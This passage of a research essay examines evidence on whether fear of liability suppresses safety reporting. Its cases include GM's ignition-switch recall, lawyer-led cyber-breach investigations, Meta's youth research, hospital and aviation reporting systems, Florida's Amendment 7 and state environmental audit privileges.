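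The study of recalls closest to this question concerns lawsuits by shareholders rather than injured customers. Between 1989 and 2015, various American states made it harder for shareholders to sue managers for neglecting their duties. Under these laws, shareholders must first ask the company's board to sue. The board usually refuses, often because its members would be among the defendants. *The Boeing Lesson* (Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) found that companies incorporated in states with these laws were almost 30% less likely to announce a recall, even after allowing for possible improvements in product quality.

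Hoffmann and colleagues found that less fear of lawsuits went with fewer recalls, the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts. This is probably because shareholders may sue managers for hiding a defect that later damages the company, which gives managers a reason to act early. Managers have more reason to wait when they fear lawsuits from injured customers, who may learn from a recall what hurt them. The study measured whether companies announced recalls, not how long they took, so it doesn't show whether the remaining recalls also came later.

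Lawsuits by injured customers can also lead to recalls. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that defends the right to sue, says in its fact sheet *Litigation’s Safety Role; Auto Recalls and Beyond* that lawsuits have exposed car defects that regulators and even manufacturers didn't know about. It also says that recalls following litigation are on average four times as large as others. But this may be because lawyers choose the most widespread defects, which offer the most clients.

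## Documents and interviews from inside organisations

Filing and recall dates show how late a company acted, but not why. Internal documents and interviews are better evidence of motive because they can show what staff thought at the time or how they later explained the delay. They can show whether staff held something back for fear of lawsuits or failed to see the danger.

### General Motors' ignition switch

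General Motors sold small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. That shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM sold the first of these cars in 2002 and did not recall any until February 2014. In a 2015 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from inflating.

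GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His law firm interviewed 230 people in about 70 days, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing.

In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) found that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to take notes. His investigators found no order against it. He called the supposed rule "an urban myth" that employees had passed on to one another for years.

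This is good evidence that legal caution affected what people wrote down, even though the rule they thought they were following may never have existed. It is weaker evidence about the recall, because staff who take no notes can still tell their managers about a danger.

### Words to avoid

In January 2008 GM trained a group of engineers in how to write about faults. The slides appear in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the settlement in which GM admitted that it had told the road-safety regulator about the switch too late. GM asked the engineers to avoid dozens of "judgment words". Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus", but others were ordinary words for describing a hazard, including "dangerous" and "serious". GM suggested replacements for a few:

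| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Defect, defective | Does not perform to design |

Lawsuits were clearly one of GM's concerns. The trainers showed engineers a memo that plaintiffs had used at trial against DaimlerChrysler, in which a manager worried that a survey would give "product liability credence" to a theory the company had ignored. They also gave examples of unhelpful comments from employees who drove company cars, beginning with "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". But they showed newspaper headlines about recalls and asked engineers to imagine their words on television, so GM was worried about publicity too.

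GM could have had either private lawsuits or the regulator in mind when it discouraged the words "defect" and "safety". A plaintiff in a product-liability suit generally has to prove a defect, and carmakers must report safety defects to the regulator, NHTSA.

Some of the advice was sensible. GM asked engineers to make sure someone dealt with every risk they identified, and to describe faults precisely. "Visible crack 25mm long" is more useful to a colleague than "flawed". But a manager also needs to know whether a crack could kill someone, and that is harder to convey without the word "dangerous". Under the consent order, GM had to disavow this kind of guidance in its training.

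The 2008 training cannot explain the early delays, because GM had closed its first inquiry into the switch almost three years earlier. GM's wording in 2005 is more revealing. In February it told dealers that the fault could cause "engine stalls". The first draft of a more formal bulletin also used the word "stall", according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), but the version GM sent out in December did not.

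GM later admitted to the Department of Justice that a senior manager had left the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. As a result, dealers who searched for that word would not find the bulletin. By 2014 only about 430 customers had received the key insert it recommended, although GM had also told dealers to offer the insert only to customers who complained.

This is the clearest evidence in the case that someone changed a safety document out of fear of the consequences. But the manager feared a regulator, so a law that kept safety reports out of private lawsuits would not have removed his reason for avoiding the word. He probably wasn't worried about the fine itself. NHTSA's maximum fine for a related series of violations was $35 million, which GM eventually paid, and a member of Congress put the company's revenue at over $150 billion. An investigation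 could also lead to a costly recall.

### Why GM's engineers did not see a safety problem

GM's engineers initially treated the fault as a matter of "customer convenience". They wrongly believed that drivers could still steer after the engine stalled, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The engineers dealing with the stalls also failed to realise that the airbags would stop working, although some GM employees had understood by 2001 that a loss of power would disable them.

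Once GM had classified the fault as an inconvenience, it could reject a repair because of its cost. In March 2005 GM closed its first inquiry without action, after engineers decided none of the proposed fixes offered "an acceptable business case". They also thought each would take too long and not fully solve the problem. One manager disagreed because he thought losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous, whatever a repair would cost, but his colleagues overruled him.

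GM disclosed the fault in part. In June 2005 it acknowledged in a press statement that a driver could shut off a Cobalt's engine by bumping the key. A GM lawyer who advised on safety and recalls approved the statement. When reporters asked further questions, the company replied that it did not consider the problem a safety concern.

Not every employee wrote cautiously. In October 2005 a GM employee's Chevrolet Impala stalled at 45 miles an hour after hitting a pothole. She emailed colleagues that this was "a serious safety problem" and that she was "thinking big recall". The House Energy and Commerce Committee heard that GM did not recall the 2006 Impala until June 2014. Her email contained three of the words that GM later asked engineers to avoid, so plain language was not enough to get the car recalled promptly.

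Some employees also feared for their jobs. One told Valukas's investigators that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed GM had forced out his predecessor for doing so. Others avoided responsibility. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas as saying that the problem passed through "an astonishing number of committees". He could not work out who had made the decisions.

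According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), the regulator, NHTSA, also missed the defect, partly because it made mistakes in analysing and responding to information it already had.

### How lawsuits both slowed and advanced the investigation

Lawsuits influenced the case more from about 2011. While GM was defending a claim over a death in Tennessee, one of its engineers told its lawyers that the airbags had failed because the ignition was recorded as off. GM then faced a risk of punitive damages and settled three months later.

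GM's lawyers also tried to get the problem fixed. In July 2011 a lawyer who handled airbag claims grew concerned that the company's safety investigators were neglecting the problem, and the legal department arranged a meeting with them, which was unusual. Little had happened by the following March, when the lawyer called another meeting.

In May 2012 engineers tested cars in a salvage yard and confirmed that most of those from model years 2003 to 2007 had weak switches. They couldn't explain why later cars seemed unaffected, because the engineer in charge of the switch had approved a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number, so nobody could tell the two apart without opening them.

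Lawyers for the family of a woman killed in Georgia were the first to discover that the switch had been changed. In April 2013 they showed the engineer X-ray photographs of an old switch and a newer one, and asked him under oath about the difference. He denied knowing of any change. The next day he took two switches apart and saw that the lawyers were right.

GM responded by hiring an outside expert for its defence in the Georgia case. Its safety investigator understood that he should pause his own work until the expert had finished, and he did not meet the expert until GM had settled the lawsuit in August. This is the strongest evidence in the case that defending a lawsuit delayed a safety decision. In June, during the pause, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt ran off the road and the airbag failed to inflate.

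The Georgia lawsuit also shows that fear of discovery can be justified. GM's outside lawyers warned that engineering documents from 2004 and 2005 would help the family argue that the company had known about the defect for nine years and done almost nothing. GM settled the case for $5 million.

GM decided to recall the cars on 31 January 2014, about 110 months after opening its first inquiry and 20 months after the salvage-yard tests. Even if legal caution caused all of the delay after those tests, it would explain less than a fifth of the total. It could have contributed earlier, but ignorance of the airbag problem and concern about cost are better explanations for those years. Neither excuses the last 20 months, when engineers knew that the switch could disable the airbags.

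Even the delay in that last period had other causes. Before announcing a recall, staff wanted to find an affordable repair, have enough parts ready and be able to give NHTSA a complete explanation. In the consent order, NHTSA barred GM from delaying recall decisions because it had not yet identified the exact cause or a remedy.

### What remains disputed

Valukas told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that he had found no employee who recognised information about the switch as safety information and deliberately withheld it. Committee members questioned whether he could rule out deliberate withholding. He had asked the main plaintiffs' lawyers to talk to him, but none had replied.

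The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of building a corporate defence against criminal charges. It argued that he had left out documents showing that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If that is right, GM used the label "customer convenience" more because it suited the company than by honest mistake. An article in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, notes that Valukas finished in two and a half months and acknowledged not reviewing all the relevant material. He also represented GM in its later settlement with the Department of Justice, so he was not a neutral investigator.

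In that settlement, GM accepted a harsher account. Prosecutors charged the company with a scheme to conceal facts from a regulator, and GM admitted that by about May 2012 some of its staff knew of a dangerous defect and had not started the recall process. Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, said GM had "actively concealed the truth", according to Michigan Public (2015). But prosecutors, like Valukas, found that the engineers who rejected a repair in 2005 had not considered the fault a safety problem.

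### Lawyers and cybersecurity breaches

A lawsuit interrupted a safety investigation at GM, but after a cyberattack, lawyers often direct the investigation from the start. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to such attacks, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers.

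A company that has lost customers' data needs to know how the attackers got in. It also expects those customers to sue and their lawyers to ask for the investigators' report. To keep the report out of court, the company tries to show that the investigators were helping its lawyers rather than doing ordinary security work. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that this affects the investigation in several ways:

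1. The company calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators.
2. The lawyer may prefer investigators who have not worked for the company before, because a court might treat a regular supplier's report as ordinary business. They then have to learn how an unfamiliar network works.
3. The lawyer limits direct contact between the investigators and the company's own technical staff, and restricts who can see the findings.
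4. The lawyer may tell the investigators not to recommend security improvements. Such advice serves a business purpose, which weakens the claim to privilege, and a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company's security had been poor.
5. In some cases the lawyer asks for no written report at all.

The people responsible for preventing another attack may therefore never see a full account of what happened. Insurers also receive less information about which precautions work.

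Lawyers have good reason to take these steps. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a report on a breach that had exposed the data of about 100 million people. The bank had hired the same investigators for similar work before the breach, and it shared the report with regulators, its accountant and dozens of employees. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Other companies could reasonably infer that sharing a report widely makes it harder to withhold from plaintiffs.

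These interviews are better evidence of a general practice than the GM case, because the interviewees described their ordinary work rather than a single scandal. They also show how legal privilege can backfire, since the company keeps it only by treating the investigation as legal work, which gives it a reason to write down and share less. A privilege that covered safety findings regardless of who commissioned or read them would not create the same incentive.

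But interviews cannot show how many later attacks a fuller report would have prevented. Technical investigators may also exaggerate the harm because they resent taking orders from lawyers. The practice affects the analysis of a breach more than its reporting, since American companies generally have to notify people whose personal data they have lost, even if the investigators' report is privileged.

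*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would give the company a financial reason to put its findings in writing, but it would also give plaintiffs another document to demand.

### Meta's research on young users

Lawyers can also influence research into harm before anyone sues over it. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research into harm to children who used its virtual reality products. Sattizahn said Meta had told researchers to delete evidence of sexual approaches to children.

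Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022, and that privacy rules require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The privacy rules could be an innocent reason for deleting some of the records, but they would not explain why lawyers would discourage researchers from studying a subject at all.

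The following month, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. She was ruling in a consumer protection suit brought by the district's attorney general. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

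Meta replied that the conversations were routine legal advice and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. This does not fully answer the judge's concern, because a company can keep its data and still leave a damaging result out of a report. But the ruling decided whether the attorney general could see the documents, and a judge can apply the exception on preliminary evidence without deciding that the company committed fraud.

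The ruling is unusually direct evidence of motive, because the judge tied the lawyers' advice to liability. The former researchers' testimony is harder to interpret. They said legal control of research tightened after 2021, when Frances Haugen, another former employee, leaked internal studies of teenagers. The leak brought Meta hostile press coverage and congressional hearings as well as legal risk, so fear of either lawsuits or bad publicity could explain the tighter control. Critics have raised a similar concern about AI companies avoiding written records of harm.

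### Hospitals that learn from lawsuits

Hospitals are a good test of whether lawsuits always make organisations secretive, because patients regularly sue them. Schwartz, whose review of earlier comparisons found little sign that lawsuits explain under-reporting, also asked hospital staff how they use information about errors. She interviewed 25 people at 15 American hospitals, then sent a survey to more than 5,000 members of a national organisation of hospital risk managers. She received 413 responses and interviewed ten of the respondents.

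The interviewees agreed that hospitals had once been secretive about errors. Incident reports traditionally went to a risk manager, whose main concern was often limiting the hospital's liability, and other staff rarely learned from them. But the interviewees said hospitals had become more willing to discuss errors with staff and patients, even though patients could still sue.

They gave several reasons for the change. Risk managers had become more interested in safety, and many states had passed laws on disclosing errors and apologising to patients. Hospitals had also found that openness could reduce their legal risk, and the law kept many of their internal discussions confidential. Given these last two reasons, hospitals may have become more open partly because it was now legally safer, which is consistent with fear of lawsuits having kept them quiet before.

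Schwartz also found that hospitals learn from the lawsuits themselves. Fewer than 5% of survey respondents said that they never or rarely used information from lawsuits in their safety work. Hospitals can learn something at each stage:

- A new claim may describe an error that nobody entered in the incident reporting system.
- Discovery may produce testimony or documents with details that the hospital did not know.
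- A group of similar claims may point to a problem with one department or procedure.
- The file of a finished case may be useful for teaching staff.

In the GM case, too, a family's lawyers found a change to the switch that the company's own investigators had missed. Lawsuits can be even more useful when information from many hospitals is combined. Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims, with producing safer practices that helped reduce deaths sharply.

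Lawsuits are still a poor measure of how often errors happen, because only a small fraction of harmed patients sue and some claims have no merit. Schwartz's interviewees said they took this into account.

The survey also has weaknesses. At most about 8% of the organisation's members responded, and those most interested in safety may have been the most likely to do so. Risk managers also have a reason to describe their hospitals as open and willing to learn. Above all, the study was about people who handle errors after the hospital hears of them, and a hospital can discuss all of those errors while its staff leave others unreported. Schwartz acknowledged that doctors and nurses continued to report too few errors.

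The study therefore counts against the claim that malpractice suits prevent hospitals from discussing errors. It is much weaker evidence about whether fear of suits keeps individual staff from reporting errors.

### Why hospitals might be different

Hospitals have legal protection that GM's engineers lacked. State peer-review laws and the federal privilege for patient safety organisations can protect analyses that staff write to improve care. A company investigating a cyberattack usually gets similar protection only if the work is connected to legal advice or a lawsuit. Hospitals may therefore be able to write down and share more of what they learn.

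Insurance may also affect how open organisations are about incidents. Hospital risk managers arrange insurance and handle enough claims to see which errors keep costing money, and preventing further injuries can save the hospital money. But insurance doesn't always encourage openness. Cyber insurers often send a policyholder to a lawyer as soon as it reports an attack, and the lawyer may then limit what investigators write.

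A defect in a car can also produce more plaintiffs than a surgeon's mistake. The mistake usually injures one patient, and a written account of it is mainly useful in that patient's lawsuit. If an engineer writes that a switch is defective, the document may apply to millions of cars, and every driver injured by the defect can use it. A carmaker therefore has more to lose by creating such a document.

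Hospitals are also under outside pressure to investigate. Since 1996 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them to analyse the causes of serious unexpected injuries. A hospital that avoids writing anything down could put its accreditation at risk. Because hospitals differ from the other organisations in so many ways, Schwartz's study cannot show whether privilege alone would have made GM or Meta more open.

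### The documents that never become public

Internal documents usually become public after a lawsuit, a government investigation or a leak. We know about GM's slides because people died and NHTSA investigated. If a company's engineers wrote frankly about a fault and its managers fixed it before anyone was hurt, the company would probably never have to release its files. Public documents can therefore make secrecy look more common than it is.

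Suppose 1,000 companies each discover a dangerous fault, and lawyers discourage written warnings at 200 of them. At those 200, more faults go unrepaired and more people sue, so documents from 10% of those companies become public, compared with 1% of the other 800. The public then sees 20 cases where lawyers discouraged warnings and 8 where they did not. Lawyers discouraged warnings in 71% of the known cases, but at only 20% of all the companies.

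Internal documents can also understate the problem. If lawyers persuade staff to write nothing, a later investigator may find no evidence that anyone recognised the danger. Settlements can have a similar effect by ending a case before a jury sees the documents. GM had settled both the Tennessee and Georgia claims before its recall made the switch a national scandal.

The interview studies avoid part of this problem because the researchers did not start from famous failures. But the findings depend on who agreed to talk and how candid they were. Researchers could learn more from a random sample of safety investigations, including those that never led to a lawsuit. Companies would have to open their files, though, and those worried about liability would be among the least likely to agree.

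## Before-and-after comparisons where legal protection changed

Comparing reporting before and after a change in legal protection helps estimate how many more reports people would file if they didn't fear lawsuits. Internal documents are less useful for this because they can show that someone had that fear, but not how many reports it prevented. The comparisons are still limited, since other things often changed in the same year as the law and hardly any of the cases below have a comparison group.

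### Denmark's air traffic controllers

The best-known example comes from Danish aviation. Before 2001, pilots and air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked prosecution, and journalists could obtain the reports. The greatest concern was losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, controllers left these unreported for fear of punishment, particularly when they were partly to blame.

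In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television. Parliament took it up and unanimously changed the law the following year. Under the new rules:

- pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and airports must report safety incidents, and can be fined if they don't;
- people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and from discipline at work;
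- the immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse; and
- the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality commits an offence.

Under the Danish law, an employer can still retrain a controller or take her off duty, but only for safety reasons. SKYbrary describes no protection from private lawsuits, so the law tests whether fear of punishment and publicity suppresses reports, not whether fear of lawsuits does.

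Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year after legal protection changed, up from 15 the year before, according to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). That is a 65-fold rise, but reports of losses of separation rose only about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. At least 930 of the 980 reports were therefore about something else.

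Many of those other reports probably had little to do with legal protection. The regulator had given controllers a list of events to report, which included failures of communication, surveillance and data systems. Controllers have no reason to expect punishment for reporting faults like a broken radar, and may have left them unreported before because nobody had asked for them.

The threefold rise in reports of losses of separation is more relevant, because controllers had been afraid to report these events. Even this rise has several possible causes. Naviair's managers wrote to every controller about the new system, and investigators held briefings to explain it. Controllers could file electronically from any computer with access to the system. A new department of six investigators and recording specialists told controllers what it had learned from their reports. In the Cochrane review, teaching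 and reminder cards also raised reports of drug reactions about threefold, without any change in the law.

### Protection and the duty to report

The Danish law also made reporting compulsory, and the duty and the immunity reinforce each other. When a controller lets two aircraft get too close, any pilot who notices must report it too. The controller is safe from punishment only if she files her own report. If she doesn't, she has also broken the law, and a pilot's report may reveal the event.

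The law therefore made reporting safer for controllers and failing to report riskier. Either change could have persuaded them to report. The figures can't show how much each contributed, because Denmark introduced the immunity and the duty in the same year, applied both to all controllers, and had no comparison group.

Pilots already had a voluntary reporting system, so new categories of event affect their figures less. Their reports rose by more than 75% in the first two years under the new law, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for an international aviation conference. That is a much smaller increase than the one among controllers, and the new duty to report could account for some of the rise among pilots.

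Reporting also stayed high. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the Danish aviation authority, gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year from the start of the system to March 2007, compared with 3,617 in 2002, the system's first full year. In the Portuguese trial, by contrast, most of the effect of a single teaching session disappeared within a year. Danish pilots and controllers had a permanent duty to report, permanent protection and regular feedback, any of which could have kept them reporting.

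The total number of reports can stay steady while particular kinds of report change a lot. In Christensen's figures for private aviation, reports of runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway when it shouldn't be) rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The authority had begun a campaign against incursions in autumn 2002. The campaign may have first made pilots more aware of the problem and then reduced it. But pilots could also have lost interest in reporting incursions, and the number of reports would fall in either case.

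### When Danish reports became public

An earlier episode in Denmark separates the effect of legal protection from the effect of a duty to report better than the 2001 law does. In 1997 the aviation authority had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. Airlines and other operators complained. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen.

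Reporting was voluntary throughout, so a change in the duty to report can't explain the fall. This is some of the best evidence from any industry that exposure reduces reporting. It isn't conclusive, because Denmark's accident investigators also stopped giving the authority additional information, which may have affected the count. Christensen doesn't give the number of reports in either year, so some of the fall could also be ordinary variation.

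Much of the later rise among pilots may have been a recovery from the drop the authority caused when it released earlier reports. Suppose pilots filed 100 reports in 1996 and 50 a year from 1998 until the new law. A 75% increase would bring the number to about 88, still below the 1996 level. The real increase was somewhat more than 75%, and the counts may not cover exactly the same reports.

Restoring protection may not undo the damage right away. When Naviair briefed its controllers on the new law, they still had doubts about its confidentiality and immunity. The Global Aviation Information Network concluded from Denmark's experience that a single breach of trust can damage a reporting system.

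Later writers have sometimes made the evidence sound broader than it is. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) says that every system that switched to confidentiality received far more reports. But one of the two works it cites as examples is by Peter Nørbjerg, Naviair's head of incident investigation, so at least part of the support for this claim is the Danish case again.

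### The American aviation scheme

The American Aviation Safety Reporting System offers narrower protection than the Danish law, but it doesn't force anyone to report:

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Who receives the report? | The aviation authority | NASA, which has no power to punish |
| Deadline for protection | 72 hours | 10 days |
| What the reporter avoids | Prosecution and discipline at work | Fines and licence suspensions by the FAA |
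| What is not covered | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, evidence that the person is unqualified, and anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years |

The American scheme grew out of a December 1974 crash in which a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Because reporting to NASA is voluntary, the scheme could provide a cleaner test of how legal protection affects reporting than the Danish law. The most useful comparison would be between the number of reports when the FAA ran the scheme and the number after NASA took over. Pilots distrusted the scheme before the move, but that doesn't show how much more they reported afterwards.

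*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. By comparison, only 14% of harm in American hospitals in 2008 was reported. Pilots are rarely to blame for hitting a bird, so they have little to fear from reporting it. But a bird strike is also hard to miss and often leaves a mark on the aircraft, and at least ten other sources supplement the FAA's main system. Any of these differences could explain the high rate.

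Wei and Heim note that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two conflict. The United States had an agency other than the regulator collect the reports. Denmark left them with the regulator and gave up most of the punishments. Both approaches protect people from the authorities when they report, but neither was designed to stop passengers from suing an airline.

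### A federal privilege for American hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a more direct test of fear of lawsuits. It made hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations privileged but didn't require hospitals to report anything, so a new duty couldn't explain any increase in reporting.

Hospitals were slow to use the privilege. The government published the detailed rules in 2008, and the first patient safety organisations then began work. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 600 randomly selected hospitals, of which 79% responded. It found that 59% of hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, but only about a third of those had done so for six years or more. By that measure, roughly one hospital in five had joined by 2012, seven years after Congress passed the Act.

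Among the hospitals that had joined, 83% said the legal protection was a very important reason. Slightly more said the same about learning from the organisation's analysis (87%) and the chance to improve safety (94%). Hospitals that had not joined gave these reasons:

- it duplicated their other safety work (97%);
- it would add to their workload (87%);
- they were unsure that the law would protect their data (nearly three-quarters);
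- they saw too little value in it (about two-thirds); and
- they were not familiar with the programme (61%).

Legal doubts were common but were not the most common reason. These doubts were about whether the Act's protection would work, so a hospital could fear lawsuits and still see no point in relying on it.

Court rulings gave hospitals some reason for these doubts. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court held that the Act protected a pharmacy's incident reports. But in 2014 Kentucky's highest court held that it did not protect reports that a hospital had created to comply with state law, and Florida's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to review either decision. In 2016 the federal government stated in guidance that information prepared for any purpose other than reporting to a patient safety organisation is not protected.

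A hospital may therefore lose the privilege because another law requires it to write the same report. Of the participating hospitals, 57% said it was difficult to work out which information the Act covered. One patient safety organisation told inspectors that some hospitals in Florida withheld safety information because of doubts about the law.

Patient safety organisations hold confidential meetings, known as safe tables, where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. One organisation said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them. It told HHS OIG that hospitals hesitated to submit reports of harm but would "talk in a protected environment". This suggests that legal privilege can encourage people to share information, though hospitals may also have joined because the meetings were more useful than filling in a form.

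### The effect on reporting in hospitals

None of these figures shows whether nurses and doctors report more incidents because of the Act. HHS OIG's two counts of hospital harm, from October 2008 and ten years later, are not a reliable before-and-after test, even though the programme was just starting at the time of the first. The counts used different kinds of surveillance, and hospitals changed in many other ways between them.

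A comparison between hospitals would be more informative. If staff at hospitals that joined a patient safety organisation reported a larger share of harm than staff elsewhere, but only after their hospitals joined, the privilege would be a plausible cause. Even then, the hospitals that join may be the ones already trying hardest to improve.

The Act has also brought together fewer reports from different hospitals than Congress hoped. In 2022 the national network of databases received about 200,000 reports, while one patient safety organisation told HHS OIG that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Some hospitals feared that the health department would use the reports to punish them. But many patient safety organisations also saw little benefit in sending data to the network, because its analysis was too general.

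The share of Medicare patients harmed in hospital barely changed, from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018. This is weak evidence about reporting, since hospitals can learn of more harm without preventing it. HHS OIG noted that little research had examined whether the programme had made patients safer nationally, although studies had found benefits from particular projects.

Experts at one patient safety group told inspectors that some hospitals may report an event to a patient safety organisation only because privilege lets them withhold it from the patient and family. If so, the Act could increase reporting within the health system while reducing disclosure to the people who were hurt.

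### Florida opens hospital records to patients

Florida changed the law in the opposite direction. In November 2004, its voters approved a constitutional amendment, known as Amendment 7, that gave patients access to hospitals' and doctors' records of "any adverse medical incident". The definition includes near misses, which could have caused an injury, and incidents that hospital safety committees had reviewed in confidence. If fear of lawsuits suppresses reports, reporting in Florida should have fallen.

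Barach (2005), in *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation*, said that fear of lawsuits did keep safety incidents from being reported. Barach, then associate dean for patient safety at the University of Miami's medical school, wrote that reporting began to decline and that many hospitals told doctors and nurses not to discuss harm to patients without a lawyer present. He also wrote that hospitals had stopped or sanitised the meetings where doctors review deaths and complications, and that many now used invented data.

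This account describes the mood in Florida's hospitals. Barach gave no figures for the decline in reporting and called the evidence about the meetings anecdotal. He was also a strong critic of the amendment.

The best official evidence concerns a new system for reporting near misses. The state created the Florida Patient Safety Corporation in 2004 to run it, and the legislature required that the system be anonymous and not be used for regulation. The corporation planned a trial with 20 hospitals, two surgery centres and two birthing centres. By November 2006, 13 hospitals and two surgery centres were reporting, according to *Patient Safety Corporation Has Made Progress; Needs to Continue Developing Its Infrastructure* (2006), a review by OPPAGA, the legislature's auditors. The auditors concluded that the amendment was discouraging hospitals, which feared that others could use their reports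 against them.

A year later the number had hardly changed. The Florida Senate's *Florida Patient Safety Corporation* (2007) puts it at 16 institutions and reports that others had declined to join until the state's highest court decided how broadly the amendment applied. This is better evidence than Barach's because hospitals were making a real choice and gave the law as their reason.

However, the near-miss system started after the amendment, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Recruiting 16 of 24 planned participants in little over a year may not be a bad result for a trial, especially when participation is voluntary and means extra work. The corporation also had an interest in blaming the low numbers on the amendment rather than on its own efforts.

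Florida had an older system that required hospitals to report the most serious harm to the state within 15 days, and it could have provided figures from before and after 2004. But researchers who assessed the system for the corporation found in 2006 that under-reporting was pervasive and the data unreliable.

On the day they approved this amendment, Floridians also approved another, under which doctors could lose their licences after three findings of malpractice. A doctor who became more secretive in 2005 could have been worried about her licence rather than about patients reading her hospital's records. Another recent law required hospitals to tell patients when they had been harmed, which might have increased or decreased reporting.

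In 2005 the legislature narrowed the amendment. In *Florida Hospital Waterman, Inc. v. Buster* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court struck down parts of the narrower version, and its 2017 ruling weakened the federal privilege. There were no reliable counts of harm and reports, so researchers could not see whether reporting rose and fell with each change in legal risk, or compare Florida with neighbouring states. The Florida evidence shows that hospitals said they were afraid and that some refused to join a new system, but not how many reports the amendment suppressed.

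### Countries with no-fault compensation

New Zealand and Denmark went further than any reporting law by removing most of the reason to sue over a medical injury. New Zealand replaced most injury lawsuits with public compensation in 1974, and Denmark began compensating patients without proof of negligence in 1992. Neither country had a national count of hospital incident reports until years later, so we can't compare reporting before and after the change. That leaves comparisons between countries, such as the claim that New Zealand's doctors under-report almost as much as American doctors.

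One possible explanation is that people with little reason to fear a private lawsuit can still fear the authorities, even when most of what they report can't be used to prosecute them. In New Zealand, airlines and other aviation operators must report accidents and serious incidents, and the authority cannot use the reports to prosecute anyone except in special cases, such as when someone gave false information or put another person in unnecessary danger. Yet in 2004 Global Aviation Information Network still described a need to move the industry away from "fear of the regulator".

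That may apply to doctors too, since no-fault compensation doesn't prevent a hospital or medical board from disciplining them. But the aviation evidence is an impression rather than a survey, and it doesn't show how many incidents went unreported.

### Environmental audits

American environmental law offers what should be a better experiment. Companies that inspect their own factories may discover that they have broken pollution rules, and states have protected them in two ways. Some passed a privilege for the inspection's findings, and some promised a safe harbour, usually called audit immunity, to companies that report the violation. According to *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies*, 27 states had passed such a privilege by around 2000, beginning with Oregon in 1993.

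States made different choices at different times, so researchers can compare companies that had a privilege, a safe harbour, both or neither. They can also compare each state before and after its law took effect. This is the only case described here that allows both comparisons.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the state laws because they could hide information from the public and weaken enforcement. In 1995 it introduced its own policy, which offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and correct their violations. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, by the economist Sarah Stafford, examined the policy's effect on whether companies complied with hazardous waste rules, not on how many violations they reported. Compliance and reporting can move in opposite directions. If a safe harbour persuades a company to report ten violations it used to hide,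 its official record gets worse even though its factory is no dirtier.

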